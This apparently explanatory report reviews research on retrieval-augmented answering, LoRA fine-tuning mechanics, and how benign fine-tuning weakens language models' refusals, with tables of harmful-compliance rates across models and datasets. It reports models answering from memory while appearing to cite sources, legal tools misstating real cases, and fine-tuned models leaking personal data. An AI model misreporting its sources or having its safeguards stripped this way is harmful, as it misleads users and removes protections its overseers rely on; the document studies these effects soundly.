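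With the retrieved passages, accuracy ranged from 42.5% for Gemma-7B to 77.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With random passages, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, Llama-2-70B 21.1% and the two Mistral models about 12%. Others followed the instruction much more closely. GPT-4o answered 2.9% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%.

These figures understate how often the models answered from memory, because they count only correct answers. A wrong answer from memory would score the same as an abstention.

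An answer from the model's memory may be true, but it is not faithful to the retrieved documents. A nurse who knows that the assistant searches the hospital's guidelines will assume that a guideline supports its answer. If the hospital's rule differs from the usual one, an answer based on the usual rule will be wrong for that hospital.

### When the documents fall short

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what models do when the retrieved text does not contain enough information to answer the question. It calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one, so an outdated guideline can be sufficient. A passage can also be relevant without being sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the same researchers, gives the example of a question about how the "404" web error got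 its number. A passage on why web pages go missing is closely related but does not answer the question.

The study used 1,452 questions from three public datasets, with up to 6,000 tokens of context per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. Its labels were correct for 93% of the 115 cases that people had also labelled. A language model then helped sort the answers into correct, abstained and wrong.

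Documents made the large models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Abstaining less can be the right behavior. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. A model without documents is often right to abstain on those questions, but once it has the documents, it should answer most of them.

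The errors matter more, and they depended on whether the context was sufficient. The clearest figures come from the 115 cases with human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
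| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Only 52 of these cases had insufficient context, so each one shifts the rate for that group by about two percentage points. Even so, Claude's rate of wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 36.5%, far too large a change to be chance. All five models abstained on at least half of the insufficient cases. They did worse on the larger datasets, where Joren and colleagues report that wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions when the context was insufficient, especially for questions that require combining several facts.

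It is less clear that documents increase the total number of wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, but the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may be harder. Joren and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same questions with and without documents. On Musique, a dataset of questions that need several facts, adding documents reduced abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%, while correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. On HotPotQA, a similar dataset, abstentions rose slightly and wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Documents can therefore reduce errors overall and still lead a model to answer questions on which it should have abstained.

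Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three datasets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by guessing on a yes-or-no question and sometimes by combining part of the answer from the documents with knowledge from training. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high, which raised the share of correct answers among the questions it did answer by up to 10%. A hospital might still prefer to block every answer that lacks sufficient context, because a correct answer that no guideline supports is hard for staff to check.

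### Why documents can push abstention either way

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, random documents generally produced the most replies that the answer was missing. This conflicts with Joren and colleagues' suggestion that any contextual information makes a model more confident, since irrelevant documents should then also reduce abstention.

Relevance explains part of the difference. Joren and colleagues used text selected for each question by a search or by the dataset's creators, so even the insufficient contexts were usually on the right subject. Such text looks like evidence, whereas an unrelated article gives a model nothing to build on. Qwen-2.5-7B fits this pattern. When asked about chemical agents, it continued from memory after relevant articles but stopped after random ones. Llama-3-8B almost never answered harmless questions from memory when its passages were random, but it added remembered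 details to harmful answers when the passages were relevant.

But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because articles on the right topic also generally increased the "not in the documents" replies in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told their models to use only the documents, which gives a model a clear reason to abstain when the answer is missing. Their questions were also harmful, so a model already likely to refuse may have given missing information as its reason.

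Most plausibly, relevant but incomplete documents make a model more likely to answer, while a strict instruction makes it less likely to. How well the instruction works depends on the model, as Phi-3-Medium's 28.8% with random passages shows. None of these studies tested this directly by varying both the instruction and the relevance of the documents on the same harmless questions.

### Legal research tools

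Retrieval is difficult in law because often no single document answers the question, and the rule that applies depends on the court and the date. A passage can match the words of a question but come from a ruling that a higher court has since overturned. Even so, the vendor LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval cut invented answers "to nearly zero".

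In a study published in a law journal in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put 202 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They ran the tests from March to May 2024. Eighty questions were general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as false if it contained an error or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted the rest, where the tool declined to answer or gave no proper support, as incomplete.

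| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 gave false answers to 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools did better, but the comparison is not quite fair because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would discourage abstention.

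Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to answer. It searches only practice articles by in-house lawyers, not cases or statutes. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 45% of its answers are false, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

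Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. U.S.*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool also repeated a statement from a Missouri ruling without citing the ruling, which the state's Supreme Court had overruled. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its answer first and then leaves out citations to overruled cases. If they are right, the claims most likely to be false are the hardest to check because their citations are missing.

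### The vendors' replies, and a court case

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the researchers should have used Westlaw's tool for such questions. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their requests for access to it, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). When they later tested Westlaw's tool, it gave false answers about twice as often as the other two tools.

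Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did, but error rates in the study were also high for general research questions, and the tools did best on questions with false premises. Mike Dahn, who heads Westlaw's product management, later argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that the debate should consider how much harm errors do. He also prefers the word "errors" to "hallucinations", which people often take to mean only invented material, though the study already defined the term more broadly.

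LexisNexis narrowed its promise when it released a second version of its tool, saying that it was not promising perfection, only that the tool's linked citations were free of hallucinations. This promise covers only a small part of what can go wrong, because a citation can be real and still not support the sentence it follows.

Both companies have since released new products, so the 17% and 33% figures apply to tools from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a commentary that faults the vendors for relying on internal data instead of publishing benchmarks. Without public data, outsiders cannot tell from the vendors' figures how much the tools have improved.

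In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The cases cited in the brief were real. The court held that the lawyer had failed in his duties by leaving staff to supervise the tool's work. In 2023, CoCounsel's original developer had said the tool would answer only from known legal sources or not answer at all, which implies that it used retrieval. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but false quotations from real cases are what one would expect when a search finds real documents and the model misreports them.

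### Systems that keep searching

Some newer systems check whether they have retrieved enough information before they answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component compares the retrieved passages and a draft answer with the question. If something is missing, such as a patient's allergies, the component requests another search for it. This is meant to keep the system from guessing or from saying "I don't know" too early.

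One retrieval system correctly answered 90.1% of the 824 questions in FramesQA, which often require facts from several documents, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Hokkaido's hospital assistant also became more accurate when the model could run its own searches. In both cases the developers tested their own system.

Both 2026 tests measured accuracy, not faithfulness. In Google's test, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer, so a correct answer from memory would count as a success. Memory could explain only a little of Hokkaido's result, because that model answered few questions correctly without documents. It could matter more on FramesQA, which includes questions about well-known television finales. Google's figure does not show whether the other 9.9% were wrong answers or abstentions, which a hospital would need to know.

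## How LoRA changes a model's weights

Unlike retrieval, LoRA changes a model's weights. Most weights are in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another by computing weighted sums. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through hundreds of these matrices before predicting the next token.

Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in every matrix. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the matrices and training a small correction to each one. They expected this to work because the changes a model needs for a new task seem to have a simple structure.

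### The formula and its settings

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank *r* is small, often 16. Suppose *r* is 1, B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 5, 6). Then BA has the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections.

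Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the original model. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with example replies and adjusts A and B to make those replies more likely, while W stays fixed. Early changes to A have almost no effect because B is still close to zero. Changes to A matter more as B grows, so the adapter effectively learns faster as training goes on, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines.

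Whoever trains the adapter chooses four main settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Common choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (*r*) | How varied the correction to each matrix can be, and how much the adapter can learn | 8 to 64, sometimes 256 |
| Scaling (α) | How strongly the correction counts | 32, or twice the rank |
| Target layers | Which matrices get a correction | Attention matrices only, or all layers |
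| Learning rate | How far each training step moves A and B | Ten or more times the best rate for full fine-tuning |

A low-rank correction can still be large. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that the correction's size depends mainly on α. Some software divides α by the square root of the rank rather than by the rank. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used this version with a rank of 16 and an α of 64, which multiplies BA by 16. The standard formula would multiply it by 4.

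"Fine-tuned with LoRA" can describe a wide range of changes to a model's weights, and safety researchers often compare results across that range. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the tests of two widely cited methods for preserving safety used different ranks, target layers, learning rates and training lengths.

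### Few weights, large effects

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. Its rank-16 adapter has

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

weights, or 0.8% as many. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices, which carry information between tokens. Two of the four are smaller than the one above, so rank-16 adapters on all of them have about 13.6 million weights in total, or 0.17% of the model. Each layer also has larger matrices, called MLP matrices, that process each token separately. Including them raises the total to about 42 million, or 0.5%.

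These percentages measure how many numbers are trained, not how much of the model changes. In the example, training 131,072 numbers can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, and the model uses the altered matrix to process every token.

Hu and colleagues showed that training a small number of weights can greatly improve a model's performance on a task. They tested GPT-3 on MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With six worked examples in its input, GPT-3 got 40.6% right, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. An adapter with 4.7 million weights, equal to 0.003% of the model's own, raised this to 91.7%, compared with 89.5% for full fine-tuning.

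"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" examines a rank-4 correction to one of GPT-3's attention matrices. The correction's overall size was about a ninth of the matrix's, but in the few directions where it acted, it was more than 21 times as strong as the original matrix. The paper suggests that the adapter amplifies features the model has already learned but seldom uses. The figure of 21 is not a general rule, because it comes from a single layer, and a rank-64 correction to the same matrix was only about twice as strong as the original in the directions where it acted.

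Some changes in behaviour also require little information. Thinking Machines estimate that training Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 maths problems supplies at most 320,000 bits, because each attempt is marked only right or wrong. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million weights, and in their tests it learned as much as full fine-tuning.

### Training on compressed weights

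LoRA saves memory during training because the computer tracks adjustments only for A and B. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. *QLoRA* (2023) saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which reduces the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4. The adapter stays at 16 bits, as *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) explains.

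Four bits allow only 16 values, so QLoRA must round each weight. It spaces the values so that roughly equal numbers of weights round to each, which puts more values near zero, where most weights lie. It also compresses the constants needed to convert the rounded weights back, which saves about 0.37 bits per weight.

The adapter therefore learns to correct a rounded copy of the original model. Institutions may later attach it to the unrounded weights. Paramkusham (2026) did this in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, training adapters for three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on 4-bit weights and running the safety tests on 16-bit weights. The results apply to the 16-bit system, so an institution that deploys the 4-bit version would need to test that version.

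### Merging an adapter, or serving many

An institution can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it into the model by computing W′ once and storing it in place of W. A merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting the correction recovers W, apart from rounding errors, but only if someone has kept the adapter. A merged model looks like any other model file, so the institution needs its own record of which original model and adapter went into it.

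An institution that needs several adapted versions of a model uses far less storage if it keeps one base model and a separate adapter for each version, rather than several full models. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need 354 gigabytes stored this way, compared with 35 terabytes as full models. Current software can keep many adapters in memory and apply different ones to requests it processes at the same time. On a hospital server that works this way, the same question can get a different answer, or a refusal, depending on which service's adapter the server applies.

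### Adding adapters together

Institutions sometimes want to combine two adapters, such as one for medical language and one for safety. Leaving out the scaling factors, the average of their corrections is

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

It may seem simpler to average the two B matrices and the two A matrices and then multiply the results, but this gives something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

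Averaging the two adapters' factors separately gives each correction half its intended weight and adds two terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither adapter learned. In the extreme case where B₂ = −B₁ and A₂ = −A₁, the two adapters make the same correction, because the minus signs cancel in the product. Averaging the factors then gives zero, although averaging the corrections would leave them unchanged.

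The correct sum, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, can be stored exactly as a single adapter by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ above A₂. Two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32.

In the first version of his study, Paramkusham merged adapters by adding their LoRA factors separately, a mistake he corrected in the second version. He was adding a safety adapter at half strength to adapters trained on medical, legal and financial data, and the mistake gave the safety adapter's own term a weight of a quarter (½ × ½) instead of a half. In the two models that had refused most harmful requests to begin with, the faulty merge raised the share of requests not refused by 9.1 percentage points compared with the domain adapter alone, while the correct merge raised it by 1.3 points. The faulty merge also left out the safety adapter's MLP corrections, so the factor mistake may explain only part of the difference.

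Even if two adapters' weight changes are added correctly, the resulting model may not combine their behaviours, because its layers interact. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on six tasks in turn and merged each adapter before training the next. The model lost its earlier skills much faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They recommend keeping adapters separate.

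### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

For some years the main reference comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning was *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on about 100,000 programming exercises and measured how often its code passed a set of tests. LoRA's pass rate was 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. When they trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code instead, even rank 256 reached only 22.4%, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

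LoRA also damaged other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After training on the programming exercises, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, and the rank-64 model averaged 50.9%. The advantage depended on the rank and the subject. After training on maths exercises, the rank-256 model averaged 56.7% and the fully fine-tuned model 55.9%.

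Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models that had reached equal accuracy on their new tasks, and found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less. The two methods also changed the weights differently. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA added what the researchers call intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix.

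These new directions caused much of the forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, reducing the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths task by only 0.1%. High learning rates produced more of these directions, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced a model's performance on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for.

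In more recent work, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning only when it covered all layers, especially the MLP matrices, and the adapter had enough capacity for the data. As a rough guide, a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising a training text takes about 1 bit per token. If the 144,000 replies from clinicians that Seegmiller and colleagues used averaged 100 tokens each, memorising them would take about 14 million bits. The 13.6-million-weight adapter described above could store about 27 million.

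Capacity does not fully explain the earlier results. The programming exercises contained 73 million tokens, and the rank-64 adapter, with about 160 million weights, should have had ample capacity for them. The results may also differ because of what was measured. Thinking Machines measured how well their models predicted the training replies and similar text, whereas Biderman and colleagues tested whether the code worked, and a small prediction error can break a program.

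The most relevant comparison for institutions is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), from the AI infrastructure company Baseten. It used 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets and nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning predicted held-out replies at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The two methods were also close on a 235-billion-parameter model. The adapters were fairly large, at rank 64 on all layers, and raising the rank further in two of the smaller models helped little.

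The learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. LoRA's best learning rate was about 33 times that of full fine-tuning in Baseten's tests and about 10 times in those by Thinking Machines, who also found that the best ratio is higher for short training runs. Alderete and colleagues tested two 400-million-parameter models and found full fine-tuning 2 to 3 points more accurate at conventional learning rates. The two methods were equivalent in the one model for which they searched for each method's best rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for nine modified versions of LoRA, which all performed within 1% to 2% of standard LoRA once each had a suitable learning rate.

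### What this predicts for safety

If LoRA learns nearly as much as full fine-tuning from a few thousand examples, the small number of trained weights is no reason to expect the model to keep refusing harmful requests. An adapter could weaken refusals by amplifying the original model's existing tendency to answer, without teaching it anything harmful.

Research on forgetting suggests that LoRA may disturb refusals less than full fine-tuning does when the rank and learning rate are modest, but more when the learning rate is high or several adapters have been merged. But those experiments measured common sense, science knowledge and text prediction, mostly in pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. Refusals could be more fragile than these abilities, because a model learns to refuse late in training and from far less data.

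## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The models then fulfilled more harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may work against that training.

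Both models are now obsolete, but researchers have since found the same effect in many newer ones. They call this benign fine-tuning, because the data are harmless and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. An attacker can deliberately undo much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small amount of harmful data.

### Eight models and five harmless datasets

In the broadest recent comparison, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 120 of these with LoRA, training each model on each of five datasets with three different random seeds. They made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three of the datasets.

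The LoRA fine-tuning used ordinary settings. It had a rank of 16 and an α of 32, adapted only the attention matrices, and ran for 200 steps of eight examples each, or 1,600 examples in all.

Cao and colleagues divide the five datasets into instruction-style and task-style data. The three instruction-style datasets pair many kinds of instructions with direct answers. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections, and Code-Alpaca covers programming. The two task-style datasets each cover a single task, with maths word problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

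They tested every model on 288 harmful requests from two common lists, AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. The table gives harmful compliance before fine-tuning and after LoRA fine-tuning, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Original | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
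|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
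| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the first seven models, that happened in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 of 21 with Dolly and 15 of 21 with Code-Alpaca. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points. In the other nine of these instruction-style runs, compliance still rose by 2 to 10 points. The eighth model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only some of its weights for each token, and its refusals weakened in all nine of its instruction-style runs.

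Fine-tuning on task-style data mostly did not weaken refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank both before and after training on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but after one training run on Alpaca it began to list the steps. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K, although GSM8K had little effect on the other seven models. Training on MedQA did not weaken OLMo's refusals.

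When fine-tuning weakened refusals, it did so early in training. Cao and colleagues followed 40 runs, one for each combination of model and dataset, and 22 ended with weakened refusals. In those 22, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after the first 200 examples, 18 points after 400, and 22 points by the end. An institution with only a few hundred examples can't assume that its dataset is too small to weaken refusals.

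The random seed also had a large effect. Runs that differed only in seed had harmful compliance rates a median of 5 percentage points apart. The gap was largest for Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on Code-Alpaca, whose three runs had rates of 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. If a hospital tests an adapter and then retrains it on the same data, the old test result may not apply to the new adapter.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA. Across the same three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after LoRA. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 41% to 71% and 23% to 34%. This fits the earlier evidence that LoRA usually disturbs a model's other abilities less. The difference should give an institution little reassurance, because LoRA still raised the number of harmful requests Llama complied with from two out of 288 to about 100 or more.

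Within the Qwen3 family, fine-tuning weakened refusals less in the larger models. Averaged over the three instruction-style datasets, harmful compliance after fine-tuning was about 27% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 19% for the 14-billion one and 17% for the 32-billion one. Size may not be the only reason, because the developers trained the two smaller models to imitate larger Qwen3 models but trained the largest of the three with reinforcement learning. All the models in the experiment were far smaller than the trillion-parameter model at Hokkaido's hospital.

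These results do not cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many of today's strongest models do. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, but left it out of the main comparison. Before fine-tuning, it finished its reasoning on 249 of the 288 harmful requests and fulfilled 44% of the requests. After training on instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning, so its answers before and after were not comparable. That loss would itself matter to an institution, because the training had removed a habit that nobody meant to change.

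### Medical, legal and financial data

Alpaca and GSM8K are research datasets, but institutions train on material from their own fields. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues tested data closer to that material in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (2026). They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, producing 16 adapted models. They used LoRA with the same rank, α and target matrices as Cao and colleagues, but with a tenth of the learning rate and one full pass through each dataset.

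They measured how often each model refused on seven lists of harmful requests and averaged the seven rates. The table gives the average before fine-tuning and the change afterwards in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
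| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 models. As in the larger experiment, training on Dolly reduced refusals far more than training on maths, which had little effect. The effect of training on code varied widely between models. It left Qwen3-4B's refusal rate almost unchanged but cut Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

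The form of the data may explain why the medical results differ from those of Cao and colleagues, whose models kept refusing after training on MedQA, a set of exam questions. In a separate test, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. A hospital that trains an adapter on its staff's replies is using data much more like the consultations than the exam questions.

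The fine-tuned clinical model sometimes failed without giving harmful help. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations over and over. A test that counts only harmful answers would score this as safe, even though the model no longer gave a usable refusal.

Seth and colleagues also trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. General tests showed little harm, with refusals of harmful requests falling only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests that broke fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so that test probably had 24 requests. If so, refusals fell by only two requests, but biased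 answers rose from 16 to 23, a clearer change. By this test, the original model was already unfit for lending, and fine-tuning made it worse.

### Customer messages and personal data

A company that trains an assistant on its real correspondence usually has customers' names and contact details in the data. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh examine whether this affects refusals as well as privacy. They trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. They prepared three versions of the messages: one with personal data removed, one with it left in, and one with it left in but the speakers' roles swapped.

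On SORRY-Bench, the average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% in the original models to below 10% after fine-tuning. Refusals weakened most when the training set contained personal data, but they also weakened without it. The models trained on personal data leaked some of it in more than a tenth of their harmful responses. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

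The original models gave strong refusals to fewer than half of the requests, so a bank or hospital that starts from a more careful model may see a different result. Choudhari and Singh conclude that institutions should treat removing personal data as a safety measure as well as a legal duty. Their results support this, but also show that removing the data is not enough to preserve a model's refusals.

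Fine-tuning can also damage a model's judgement about privacy while its refusals stay intact. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned six open and commercial models on harmless data. The models became worse at judging when to share information. They passed private details to software tools and carried them into other conversations where they did not belong. The training data that caused this included emotional conversations, information about users, and code that printed a program's internal values. The same models still scored high on standard safety tests, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

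### Training in languages other than English

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the language of the training data matters. They wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English with the help of a language model, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They trained LoRA adapters for six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, one language at a time, and ran SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language.

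The table shows harmful compliance on the English test for the smallest model in each family, depending on the language of the training data.

| Model | Original | English | Portuguese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Apart from translation errors, every column used the same training content, yet the results differ by up to 36 points within a row. Llama's compliance barely changed after training in English but rose by about 15 points after training in Portuguese or Hindi. Qwen appears to have become safer, but it also fulfilled fewer harmless requests, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect it was breaking down.

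The larger models changed less on the English test, but for Gemma-3-4B that test was misleading. English training hardly affected the model, and training in other languages generally lowered its harmful compliance in English. But the version trained in Portuguese fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model. A Portuguese hospital that tested this version only in English would have missed the increase.

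General ability did not reliably predict safety. Across the six models, scores on a short test of general knowledge sometimes rose with harmful compliance, sometimes fell as it rose, and sometimes showed no clear relation to it. All six models are much smaller than those most institutions would now give staff, and Hawkins and colleagues saw the most drastic changes in the smallest ones, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models. The risk of testing in the wrong language is easier to generalise because it does not depend on the size of the change.

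### Runs that left refusals intact or strengthened them

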